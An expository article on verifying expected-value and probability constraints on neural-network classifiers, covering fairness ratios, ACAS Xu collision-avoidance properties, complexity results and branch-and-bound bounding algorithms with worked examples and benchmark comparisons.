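# Safety and fairness requirements on classifiers written as expected-value constraints, and how they are verified

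## What an expected-value specification is, and what verifying one requires

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a radar reading, one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer produces one raw score, or logit, per label. The softmax function turns the logits into label probabilities that sum to one by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability, and users often read that probability as the classifier's confidence.

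A specification is a requirement on a model's behaviour stated precisely enough to prove or refute. Verification means proving or refuting it by mathematical reasoning about the network itself, whereas testing only tries some examples. Much of the research has dealt with requirements that must hold for every input in a set, for instance that no tiny change to the pixels of a given photograph changes its label. Such a requirement is pointwise, so a single exception violates it. Many other requirements on classifiers concern how often an outcome occurs. An aircraft engineer may tolerate unsafe advisories if they are rare enough. A labour regulator compares the rates at which two groups are hired, which cannot be determined from any single applicant's result.

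### Averages and probabilities

An expected-value constraint requires the average of some function c of a model's output y to stay on one side of a threshold t, as in E[c(y)] ≤ t. The requirement has to hold for a particular probability distribution over inputs, called the input distribution. Drawing inputs from it produces a distribution over outputs, called the output distribution, which also reflects any randomness inside the model, such as weights that change from run to run. The average is over this output distribution.

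Any bound on a probability can be written as a bound on an expected value. Let c equal 1 when the output is unsafe and 0 when it is safe. If 3 out of 1,000 equally likely inputs lead to an unsafe output, the average of c is 3/1,000, which is the probability of an unsafe output. A function like c is called an indicator and is written 1{…}.

Pointwise verification determines whether a network ever violates a requirement, but not how often. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) includes a toy network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should never output a negative number. On the input (1, 0), the hidden layer computes 5 and −1, the ReLU turns these into 5 and 0, and the output is −5. This counterexample shows that the network violates the requirement, but a network that failed at only one point would get the same verdict. Marzari and colleagues checked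 a grid of inputs spaced 0.01 apart and found violations at 8,951 of the 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%.

### Where the formulation came from

The idea of verifying such rates for decision-making software comes partly from program verification, where an engineer states a precondition on a program's inputs and proves that a postcondition holds whenever the program runs. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) replaced the precondition with a probability distribution, called a population model. Its postcondition was that the program's probability of hiring a minority applicant, divided by its probability of hiring a non-minority applicant, must exceed 1 − ε.

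Albarghouthi and colleagues give the example of a small hiring program that never looks at ethnicity. It hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. In the population model, experience averages 10 years and college rank averages 25, but minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower. These figures give hiring rates of about 9% for minority applicants and 19% for the others, a ratio near one half. The disparity depends on both the program and the population, so someone who read only the code would miss it. Albarghouthi and colleagues imagined a government agency publishing an official population model that employers would have to check their software against.

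Randomness inside the model led a second group to a similar place. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, looked at networks that draw a random number z, usually from a Gaussian distribution, each time they run. A Gaussian variable can take any value, however extreme, and an extreme enough value can produce garbage. A guarantee over every z would therefore be hopeless or trivial. They asked instead that, for every input x in a set, the output break a linear constraint with probability at most ε:

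Pr[cᵀf(x, z) + d ≥ 0] ≤ ε for every x.

This requirement applies to each input separately and averages over the model's own randomness. It was tested on a neural process, a network that predicts an unknown curve from a few known points. The training curves were cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. With ε at 0.01, the proven upper and lower bounds on the predictions rose from left to right, as such a curve should.

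*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) writes fairness rules as constraints on averages, for use in training. It collects a classifier's conditional averages into a list μ(h) and expresses the fairness rule as linear inequalities, Mμ(h) ≤ c. Each entry has the form E[g | event], where the event may mention a person's group or true outcome. Demographic parity requires that E[h(X) | A = a], the rate of favourable decisions in group a, equal the overall rate E[h(X)]. Equalized odds requires the same equality separately among people whose true outcome is positive and among those whose true outcome is negative. Each equality becomes two inequalities, and a small positive number on the right-hand side allows slack. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) writes equalized odds in the same way for classifiers with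 more than two labels.

### A bound that must hold for every distribution in a set

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, gave the subject a general statement. Write φ for the network, which may be random, and φ(p₀) for its output distribution when the inputs follow p₀. Let P₀ be a set of input distributions, and let ψ be a function that takes a whole output distribution and returns one number. The task is to check that

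ψ(φ(p₀)) ≤ 0 for every p₀ in P₀.

If P₀ has one member, the input distribution is known exactly. Usually it is not, and P₀ has more members. For example, if an engineer knows only that sensor noise averages zero and never exceeds a certain size, P₀ contains every distribution that fits that description. A guarantee that holds for every distribution in P₀ is called distributionally robust.

To prove the statement, it is enough to show that some upper bound on ψ(φ(p₀)) over P₀ is at most zero. Searching over probability distributions is hard because the space has infinitely many dimensions, but the problem becomes much easier when ψ is an expected value, ψ = E[c(y)], with the threshold absorbed into c. If a distribution p draws from q with probability 0.3 and from r with probability 0.7, the average of c under p is 0.3 times its average under q plus 0.7 times its average under r. The network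 preserves such mixtures, so a 30/70 mixture of inputs produces the same 30/70 mixture of outputs, even if the network is non-linear in each input. The expected value is therefore linear in the input distribution, and its value for a mixture cannot exceed the largest of its values for the distributions being mixed.

If P₀ contains every distribution on some set of inputs, the worst one puts all its weight on the single worst input, so it is enough to search over points instead of distributions. Requiring something on average under every such distribution is then the same as requiring it for every input. An average requirement is weaker than a pointwise one only to the extent that P₀ leaves distributions out. When P₀ leaves some out, searching over points is no longer enough for the input itself, but it is still enough at the later layers in the functional Lagrangian method that Berrada and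 colleagues built on this form.

Ordinary pointwise robustness is a special case. A distribution that puts all its weight on one point x is a Dirac distribution, δₓ. Let P₀ hold the Dirac distributions at all points within distance ε of a given image whose correct label is i. The requirement for each wrong label j is

E[softmax(y)ⱼ − softmax(y)ᵢ] ≤ 0,

so that the correct label keeps the higher probability. (The formula printed in the paper has the two terms the other way round, which would require the wrong label to win.) For a network without randomness there is nothing left to average, and the condition is the familiar one. For a network with random weights, the average runs over the weights. The 2018 requirement of Dvijotham and colleagues fits too: P₀ again holds single points, and c is the indicator of a violation minus ε.

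### Ratios and conditional rates

Group fairness sits awkwardly in this scheme, because the rate within a group is a quotient. The share of women who get a loan equals the probability that an applicant is a woman and gets the loan, divided by the probability that an applicant is a woman. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use a form made for such quantities:

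f(p₁, …, pᵥ) ≥ 0, where each pᵢ = Pr[gᵢ(x, net(x)) ≥ 0].

Each gᵢ describes an event in terms of the input and the network's output, and f combines the probabilities of those events using addition, multiplication, division and monotone functions such as minimum and maximum. The requirement holds when the value of f is zero or more, which is the reverse of the earlier sign convention.

Demographic parity can be specified with four probabilities. Let p₁ be the probability that an applicant belongs to the disadvantaged group and is approved, p₂ the probability that an applicant belongs to that group, and p₃ and p₄ the same two probabilities for the advantaged group. Then f = p₁p₄/(p₂p₃) − γ is the ratio of the two groups' approval rates minus γ, the smallest ratio allowed. γ is often set to 0.8, the figure used in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". Boetius and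 colleagues express "belongs to the group and is approved" as a single inequality by taking the minimum of two numbers, which is non-negative exactly when both are. Suppose 30% of applicants are disadvantaged and the rest are advantaged, with p₁ = 0.06 and p₃ = 0.21. The approval rates are then 20% and 30%. Their ratio is 0.67, so the classifier fails at γ = 0.8.

How much the ratio matters depends on what is known about the groups. If their shares are fixed at 0.3 and 0.7, the division is by constants, and the whole requirement collapses into one expected value:

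E[1{yes} · (1{disadvantaged}/0.3 − 0.8 · 1{advantaged}/0.7)] ≥ 0.

With the numbers above, this average is 0.20 − 0.24 = −0.04, which again violates the constraint. If the shares are uncertain, multiplying out gives p₁p₄ − 0.8·p₂p₃ ≥ 0. Products of probabilities are not linear in the distribution, so the argument that reduced the search to single points no longer works.

Neither form can replace the other. In principle, ψ can be any function of the output distribution, including a ratio if the network copies the applicant's group to its output. But the algorithms that Berrada and colleagues tested require ψ to be an expected value. Boetius and colleagues allow ratios, but they fix one input distribution for each probability and exclude random networks. Their form also uses only finitely many probabilities, while the average of a continuous quantity such as a softmax score requires infinitely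 many, one for each level the score might exceed.

The table puts four common requirements into symbols.

| Requirement | Formula | What it is built from |
|---|---|---|
| The output is rarely unsafe | E[1{y is unsafe}] − ε ≤ 0 | One expected value |
| Two groups get the favourable decision at similar rates | p₁p₄/(p₂p₃) − γ ≥ 0 | Four probabilities |
| Confidence stays low on unfamiliar images | E[softmax(y)ᵢ] − p_max ≤ 0 for every label i | One expected value per label |
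| The predicted label is usually right | α − E[1{predicted label = true label}] ≤ 0 | One expected value over inputs paired with true labels |

The third row averages the softmax outputs before comparing labels, which can hide overconfidence. If a network is shown a noisy picture of something it has never seen, and puts 0.99 on "cat" for half the noise patterns and 0.99 on "dog" for the other half, its expected softmax is at most 0.5 for every label. It therefore passes a threshold of 0.6 although every answer it gives is overconfident. A stricter requirement would bound E[maxᵢ softmax(y)ᵢ], which is also an expected value. The accuracy row needs a joint distribution over inputs and their true labels, but in practice one has only a data set drawn from it, as Agarwal and colleagues note of their own setting.

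In *Towards a Unified Framework for Probabilistic Verification of AI Systems*, Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani write equality of opportunity, monotonicity and the agreement of a compressed network with its original as probabilities or ratios of probabilities. They prefer to compute the probability itself because a yes-or-no answer does not show how far a system is from meeting its requirement. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compute a guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour.

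### Quantities that are not a single average

The variance of a score is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and the second term makes it nonlinear in the input distribution. If one input has score 0 and another has score 1, a distribution concentrated on either input has variance zero, but an even mixture of the two has variance 1/4. A verifier that searched only over single inputs would return zero and miss the worst case.

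Quantiles are a milder problem, because a bound on a quantile at a stated threshold can be written as an ordinary expected-value constraint. For example, "the median score is at most t" means that the score is at most t with probability at least one half. The median itself is not the average of anything fixed in advance, so finding its value takes a series of such checks at different thresholds.

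Some fairness definitions fail because they condition on the classifier's prediction. Predictive parity, for example, compares groups on how often a favourable prediction turns out to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues exclude it, along with calibration, because they require conditioning events that don't depend on the classifier, which changes during training. This is less of an obstacle for verification, where the classifier is fixed. Predictive parity then becomes another ratio of probabilities, as long as the distribution covers true outcomes as well as inputs. Requirements on pairs of inputs, such as treating similar people alike, need two runs of the network and raise separate problems.

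### What counts as a proof

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement and never reports a false counterexample. It is complete if it settles every problem in its class in finite time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "undecided" is sound. A probably sound verifier gives certificates that are correct except with a small probability fixed in advance, a risk usually accepted for the sake of speed. Boetius and colleagues prefer certainty for high-risk uses and prove their own verifier sound. Their proof of completeness requires that f not equal exactly zero. If a hiring network's true ratio is exactly 0.8 and the threshold is 0.8, a program that computes ever-tighter bounds on the ratio may never reach an answer. Changing the threshold slightly avoids the problem.

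Bound propagation, the basic tool for sound reasoning about networks, computes guaranteed ranges layer by layer. Its simplest version is interval arithmetic. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The term 2x₁ lies in [0, 2] and −3x₂ lies in [−3, 0], so the sum with the constant lies in [−2, 3]. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends gives [0, 3]. This range proves that the output never exceeds 4, but it doesn't settle whether the output stays below 2.

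Interval arithmetic gives the exact range for a single neuron, but the range becomes too wide across layers because the method does not track which neurons share inputs. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x) for x in [0, 1] and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Splitting the input range in half narrows this to [−0.5, 0.5] on each half.

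Cutting the input space into rectangles also lets a verifier turn ranges into probabilities, and branch and bound automates the cutting. Suppose the two inputs of the first neuron are uniformly distributed and the output must be at most 2 with probability at least 0.8. Interval arithmetic shows that the output cannot exceed 2 when x₂ is at least 1/3, a region with probability 2/3. The same holds when x₂ is below 1/3 and x₁ is at most 1/2, which adds 1/6. The proven total is 5/6 (the exact probability is 11/12), which is above 0.8, so the verifier can stop with one rectangle undecided.

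### Why exact answers are expensive

Even the pointwise question, whether some allowed input of a ReLU network leads to a specified output, is NP-complete, as Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and no known algorithm solves all their instances in time polynomial in their size. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network.

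The puzzle is 3-SAT: given a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables or their negations by "or", find values that make every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − x acts as "not". The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) acts as "or", since it gives 0 when all three inputs are 0 and 1 otherwise. Adding up the clause outputs acts as "and", because the sum equals the number of clauses only when every clause is true. Sälzer and Lange work through the formula

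(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

The resulting network outputs 3 exactly when its input solves the puzzle. If 3 is the "bad" output, finding a bad input means solving 3-SAT.

Real networks also accept numbers between 0 and 1, so the construction must detect them. The function ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1, so requiring it to be zero for each variable rules out everything in between. An earlier proof, by Guy Katz and colleagues in 2017, used a detector that let in-between values through, and Sälzer and Lange repaired it. They also supplied a missing argument that the problem is in NP. Every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once we guess which ReLUs do which, the network is linear, and a linear program can check the guess in polynomial time. The difficulty is that k ReLUs allow up to 2ᵏ guesses.

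Simplifying the network does not help much. The purely linear nodes in the construction can be replaced with ReLU nodes because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a simple upper limit on a single output is coNP-hard even with only one hidden layer. (The class is coNP rather than NP because the task is to prove that no bad input exists, not to find one.) *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves NP-completeness for deep networks with only four neurons per layer and a single input between 0 and 1, by encoding a list of true-or-false values in the base-4 digits of that input. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and its complexity is still unknown for widths two and three.

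Verifying an expected-value constraint requires knowing how probable the bad inputs are, not just whether one exists. In the puzzle above, each clause rules out two of the sixteen possible assignments, no assignment breaks two clauses, and ten solutions remain. If all sixteen binary inputs are equally likely, the network gives the bad output with probability 10/16. Computing that probability exactly also gives the number of solutions to the puzzle, and counting the solutions of 3-SAT is complete for the class #P, the counting counterpart of NP. Marzari and colleagues use this to prove that counting a network's bad inputs is #P-complete. The counting version of an NP-complete problem need not be #P-complete, but their proof works because each solution of the formula corresponds to exactly one bad input. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) had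 already shown #P-hardness for binarized networks, a restricted class whose inputs are all +1 or −1.

Marzari and colleagues assume that inputs come from a finite grid, because computers store finitely many digits. The 3-SAT construction depends on this assumption. If inputs were continuous, the bad inputs in the construction would be isolated points, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. Continuous problems are hard for a different reason. As Albarghouthi and colleagues point out, the probability of an outcome is a weighted volume, and computing the volume of even one convex polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces) is #P-hard.

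A specification requires only deciding whether a probability is above or below a threshold, which in general is not much easier than computing an exact count. Bournez and colleagues consider networks with three neurons per layer on a discrete set of inputs. They prove that deciding whether more than half of those inputs give output zero, an expected-value constraint with a threshold of one half, is complete for PP, a class that contains all of NP.

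Boetius and colleagues remark that these worst-case results do not determine which problems are solvable in practice. Verifying a network whose true failure rate is far below the permitted one may require only crude bounds, as it did for the single neuron. Exact counting becomes impractical much sooner as networks grow. Marzari and colleagues found their exact method unworkable for even moderately large networks, so they added a randomized method whose bounds on the violation rate are probably, but not certainly, sound.

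## The probability that a collision-avoidance network gives an unsafe output

The ACAS Xu system advises uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. One version consists of 45 neural networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). N4,3, for example, is the network for the fourth advisory and the third time value. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each and outputs a score for each of the five advisories: "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

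Guy Katz and colleagues published a set of safety properties for these networks in 2017, and researchers have since used them to test verifiers. Property φ2 covers a distant, slow intruder, at least about 55,948 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. It requires that "clear of conflict" not have the highest score, which would make it the worst of the five options. A network that violates φ2 advises a turn that seems unnecessary, which is bad advice but does not in itself mean a collision.

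In its original form φ2 is pointwise. As a bound on a probability it becomes

Pr[net₁(x) > max(net₂(x), …, net₅(x))] ≤ ε,

where net₁ is the score of "clear of conflict" and x is uniform over the region that φ2 covers. (The formula that Boetius and colleagues print takes the maximum over all five scores, "clear of conflict" included, and so could never register a violation.) Under a uniform distribution the violation rate is simply the share of the region's volume where the network breaks φ2. Real encounters do not spread evenly over that region, so a rate of 1% does not mean one bad advisory per hundred encounters.

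### Bounding the probability box by box

Computing such a rate exactly is #P-complete, so Boetius and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound and keep tightening them. Their algorithm, ProbabilityBounds, bounds a single probability p = Pr[g(x) ≥ 0], where g combines the network with the event of interest. For φ2, g is positive where the network violates the property. The algorithm starts with the whole input space as one box and with the bounds 0 and 1, then repeats four steps.

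1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probability, as many as the hardware can process at once.
2. Compute a guaranteed range for g on each selected box by bound propagation.
3. If the range lies entirely at or above zero, remove the box and add its probability to the lower bound. If the range lies entirely below zero, remove the box and subtract its probability from the upper bound.
4. Cut each of the other selected boxes in two along one input, and return to step 1.

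A network with a single neuron illustrates the algorithm. Let g(x) = max(x₁ + x₂ − 0.2, 0) − 1, with x uniform on the unit square. Then g is at least zero exactly when x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.2, which is a triangle in the upper right corner with two sides of length 0.8, so the true probability is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. The algorithm works only with ranges. On the whole square, x₁ + x₂ runs from 0 to 2 and g from −1 to 0.8. Because g's range includes values on both sides of zero, the probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

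After two rounds of cutting, there are four equal boxes. In the lower left box, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, so g is at most −0.2 and the upper bound on p drops by 0.25. g ranges from −0.7 to 0.3 in the upper left and lower right boxes, and from −0.2 to 0.8 in the upper right box. These three boxes stay undecided because g can take either sign in each, so the bounds on p are [0, 0.75].

With sixteen boxes, three near the upper right corner lie wholly inside the triangle and six near the lower left corner lie wholly outside it, so the bounds become [3/16, 10/16], or [0.1875, 0.625]. A grid of 64 boxes would give about [0.234, 0.438]. The algorithm doesn't need the full grid, because it doesn't split boxes that are already decided. It can also decide large pieces at once. For example, where x₁ ≥ 0.75 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, the sum is at least 1.25, so that piece needs no further splitting. If the specification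 were p ≤ 0.7, the verifier could stop at sixteen boxes. For p ≤ 0.33, it would have to keep splitting for much longer.

For the ranges in step 2, Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, a form of bound propagation that is usually tighter than interval arithmetic. Where a neuron's input may be negative or positive, CROWN bounds the ReLU between two straight lines. For an input between −3 and 2, the upper line is 0.4x + 1.2, which touches the ReLU at both ends, and the lower line is 0. CROWN then uses these lines to write the bounds in terms of the network's inputs, where terms that several neurons share can cancel. For example, it gives exactly 0 for the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0, 1], which interval arithmetic placed between −1 and 1.

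Step 3 requires the probability that the inputs lie in a box. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of the probabilities that each input lies in its interval. Correlated Gaussian inputs do not allow this, but they are a linear transformation of independent Gaussian variables, so the verifier can treat the transformation as an extra first layer of the network.

The obvious rule for choosing the input in step 4 is to cut the longest side. Boetius and colleagues prefer to try each input with quick interval arithmetic and take the cut that looks most likely to decide a box. On 18 fairness problems with a limit of 15 minutes each, the longest-side rule solved 8 and their preferred rule solved all 18.

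### Why the bounds are sound, and when they meet

The bounds are sound because a box enters the totals only when it lies entirely on one side. The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The lower bound excludes the probability of the undecided boxes, and the upper bound includes it. The bounds hold after every round, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid range. The implementation does not control for floating-point rounding, so strictly speaking the proof covers only the algorithm in exact arithmetic.

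Boetius and colleagues prove that the two bounds converge to p under four conditions:

- The range for g shrinks to a single value as the box shrinks to a point.
- The splitting rule keeps coming back to every input.
- The selection rule eventually reaches every box that has positive probability.
- The probability that g equals exactly zero is zero.

The earlier example g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0, 1], now with interval arithmetic, shows why the last condition is included. The requirement g ≥ 0 holds everywhere, so p = 1. But on a box of width w, interval arithmetic computes the range −w to w, which always includes negative values. The algorithm therefore never decides a box, however finely it cuts, and the bounds on p stay at 0 and 1.

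CROWN meets the first condition, even though it can give a looser range for a smaller box. For a ReLU on [−3, 2], its lower bound is 0. On [−1, 2], it uses the lower line x instead, and the bound falls to −1. The proof shows that CROWN's ranges always lie inside those of a cruder method, whose ranges do shrink steadily as the box shrinks.

The preferred splitting rule can neglect an input, so it fails the second condition. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover the configuration that Boetius and colleagues used in their main experiments, although the soundness result does. A variant that cuts the longest side at every tenth level restores the convergence guarantee. It also solved all 18 fairness problems, a little more slowly.

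### Results on ACAS Xu

Boetius and colleagues compared ProbabilityBounds with two tools by Luca Marzari and colleagues. ProVe_SLR computes the violation rate exactly, while ε-ProVe gives an upper bound that, in this comparison, holds with 99.9% confidence. The table lists the violation rates of φ2 for three networks.

| Network | ProbabilityBounds, 10 s | 1 min | 1 h | Exact rate and time (ProVe_SLR) | Upper bound and time (ε-ProVe) |
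|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, 8 h 46 min | 3.61%, 65 s |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, 12 h 21 min | 0.73%, 20 s |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, 4 h 35 min | 4.52%, 57 s |

How useful a range is depends on the threshold, the violation rate an engineer will tolerate. For N4,3, the algorithm proves within ten minutes that the network meets a 2% threshold, since the upper bound is then 1.92%. Within an hour it proves that the network fails a 1% threshold, but it still cannot decide a 1.5% threshold because the true rate is so close to it. A lower bound above zero also shows that the network violates the pointwise property, because the algorithm has found whole boxes of counterexamples.

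ProVe_SLR ran on better hardware. Its machine had a 14-core processor from 2022 and a graphics card, while ProbabilityBounds ran on a four-core desktop processor from 2013 with no graphics card. However, ProVe_SLR was solving the harder problem of computing the exact rate, which ProbabilityBounds could not do in an hour.

The three networks in the table make ProbabilityBounds look better against ε-ProVe, which ran on the same old desktop computer, than it does overall. Boetius and colleagues call these networks outliers. Across all 36 networks to which φ2 applies, ProbabilityBounds reached a tighter bound in less time than ε-ProVe on 13. On 20 networks, ε-ProVe's bound was still tighter after ProbabilityBounds had run for a minute. (The ε-ProVe figures in this longer comparison differ from those in the table, for example 2.43% in 41 seconds for N4,3, and the paper gives no reason.) The contrast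 is sharpest where violations are very rare or absent. For N4,2, ε-ProVe arrived at 0.00% in one second, while ProbabilityBounds could rule out only rates above 1.37% after a minute. Sampling can quickly give high confidence when it keeps finding safe points, whereas a proof has to cover the whole volume.

Some properties are far harder to verify than φ2. After an hour, the bounds on the probability of an unsafe output were 0% to 30.45% for property φ7 on N1,9, and 0% to 15.23% for φ8 on N2,9.

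The second ACAS Xu experiment measured robustness, again as a probability. It bounded the probability of each of the five advisories when the first two inputs vary uniformly around a reference point, by up to 5% of their full range. The 25 reference points gave 125 problems, and ProbabilityBounds ran on each until its two bounds were at most 0.1 percentage points apart. This took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most. SpaceScanner, which Hayes Converse and colleagues published in 2020, had needed an average of 33 minutes per problem. It divides the input space into polytopes by running the network on concrete inputs and recording the conditions that each run satisfies.

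The running times compared here come from two papers and were measured on different machines. SpaceScanner had a 2017 server processor and up to 46 threads, so hardware does not explain why it was slower. Its code is not public, and neither are the ACAS Xu training data, so Boetius and colleagues drew their own reference points at random. Around each of their 25 points, "clear of conflict" was the most likely advisory, with a probability of at least 62%, whatever the advisory at the point itself. Converse and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about the network, but Boetius and colleagues note that 25 points are too few to support either conclusion.

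### Why cutting up the inputs fails in high dimension

The robustness test took 21 seconds largely because only two inputs varied. Most of the time is spent on boxes that straddle the boundary between g ≥ 0 and g < 0. In the worked example, each halving of the box sides roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes, from 3 to 7 to 13, and roughly halves the undecided probability. With n inputs the boundary has n − 1 dimensions, so each halving multiplies the number of undecided boxes by about 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 16 for five inputs.

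The timings for ACAS Xu fit this rough rule fairly well. Increasing the computation time from one minute to one hour narrowed the range for N4,3 from 1.65 to 0.62 percentage points, a factor of 2.7, close to the predicted 2.8 (the fourth root of 60). The range for N5,8 narrowed by a similar factor, and the range for N4,9 by about seven, more than predicted. The rule implies that this approach is impractical for even a small greyscale image with 784 pixels, because halving every side once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶.

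Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, avoid the problem by splitting on neurons instead of inputs. One branch assumes that a neuron's pre-activation, the number that goes into its ReLU, is negative, and the other assumes that it is not, so the ReLU is linear in each branch. The worked example needs only one split. Where x₁ + x₂ − 0.2 is negative, g equals −1, so this branch adds nothing to the probability that g is at least zero. In the other branch, g equals x₁ + x₂ − 1.2, which gives a probability of exactly 0.32, whereas splitting the inputs into sixteen boxes only showed that it was between 0.1875 and 0.625.

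In a larger network, a branch is a list of assumptions about which ReLUs are active or inactive, and linear bounds like CROWN's turn each assumption into inequalities on the inputs. A stricter version of these inequalities gives a lower bound on the branch's probability, and a looser version gives an upper bound. The algorithm always splits the branch with the largest difference between the two bounds. It always finishes, because a network has finitely many neurons and the bounds are equal once no ReLU in a branch is ambiguous. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of ambiguous neurons, but not with the number of inputs.

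Neuron splitting produces branches that are polytopes rather than boxes, and the probability of a polytope takes a lot of computation. Boetius and colleagues had already called neuron splitting a promising direction and identified this computation as the obstacle. Wang and Tsiotras prove their method sound and complete assuming these probabilities are exact, but in their experiments they estimated them by random sampling, with a confidence above 99.99% on nearly all problems. Their certificates are therefore only probably sound, while those of ProbabilityBounds have no sampling error.

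Wang and Tsiotras tested local robustness, meaning whether a correctly classified input keeps its label with probability at least 0.95 when a little Gaussian noise is added. Each problem had a 120-second limit. One version of BaB-prob works through the layers in order, while the other scores neurons by how much a split should improve the bounds. The table shows the share of problems each method settled. The first three rows come from the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural-network verifiers, and the others from networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10).

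| Test set | Inputs | Boetius and colleagues | BaB-prob, in order | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 256 neurons | 784 | 23% | 100% | 87% |
| MNIST, 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 7% | 57% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 convolutional layers, 32 channels | 3,072 | 0% | 13% | 33% |

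Neuron splitting overtakes input splitting somewhere between five and thirty inputs. Input splitting is still clearly better on ACAS Xu, but it hardly works on images. Neuron splitting does work on images, though it settles only a third of the problems on the convolutional network in the last row. The noise in the image tests was also very small. For MNIST, 99.7% of it fell within a distance of 0.02 of the original image.

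### Better cuts, and distributions that nobody knows exactly

The other approach keeps the boxes but places the cuts more cleverly. Li and colleagues do this for Gaussian inputs. They call their boxes probabilistic hulls and choose them so that most lie well clear of the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The algorithm takes the most probable undecided box, samples points in it and runs the network on them. If it finds both safe and unsafe points, it tends to discard those whose outputs are far from the boundary, then fits a regression tree to the rest. Such a tree predicts a number by comparing individual inputs with thresholds, such as whether input 3 is below 0.4, so its leaves are boxes. These become the new hulls, and CROWN checks each one. The samples affect only where the cuts are made, so an unlucky sample can slow the algorithm but cannot produce a false certificate.

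Li and colleagues compared this method with ProbStar, a 2023 tool that carries sets of inputs through the network symbolically, on nine ACAS Xu networks. The guaranteed range for the probability of safe behaviour was 0.015 to 0.076 wide with the new method and 0.046 to 0.120 wide with ProbStar. On N1,6, for example, the new method gave 0.985 to 1.000 in 47 seconds, and ProbStar gave 0.934 to 0.997 in 316 seconds. The new method ran on a graphics card, which ProbStar cannot use. The narrower ranges came entirely from better lower bounds. ProbStar had the tighter upper bound on eight of the nine networks, so it had proved more of the input space unsafe.

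These numbers are not comparable with the violation rates of φ2 above, because the inputs are Gaussian instead of uniform and Li and colleagues call an output unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, which means the network recommends it. They also ran a basic branch-and-bound method, which finished none of the nine networks within two hours. That method always cut the longest side, the rule that did so badly in the tests by Boetius and colleagues, so the result does not show how ProbabilityBounds performs at its best. Li and colleagues chose the settings for their own method by trying 250 combinations on N1,6, one of the nine test networks.

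Li and colleagues' second benchmark is a controller with nine inputs that lands a simulated rocket on a platform at sea. The controller must not tilt the rocket further when the rocket is already leaning. On four problems, the new method's ranges for the probability of an unsafe output were 0.65, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.08 wide, against 0.72, 0.83, 0.55 and 0.36 for ProbStar. It took 13 to 34 seconds, while ProbStar took about two to four minutes. This is a clear improvement, but a range 0.65 wide is of little use for certifying a rocket. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in the worst case, the number of boxes still grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

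All these methods take the input distribution as given, but an engineer may know roughly how each sensor reading varies and very little about how the readings vary together. In the worked example, the probability that g ≥ 0 was 0.32 under the assumption that x₁ and x₂ are uniform and independent. If x₂ instead always equals 1 − x₁, both inputs are still uniform, but their sum is always 1 and the probability is zero. If x₂ equals 1.2 − x₁ whenever x₁ is at least 0.2, and equals x₁ otherwise, both inputs are still uniform and the probability is 0.8.

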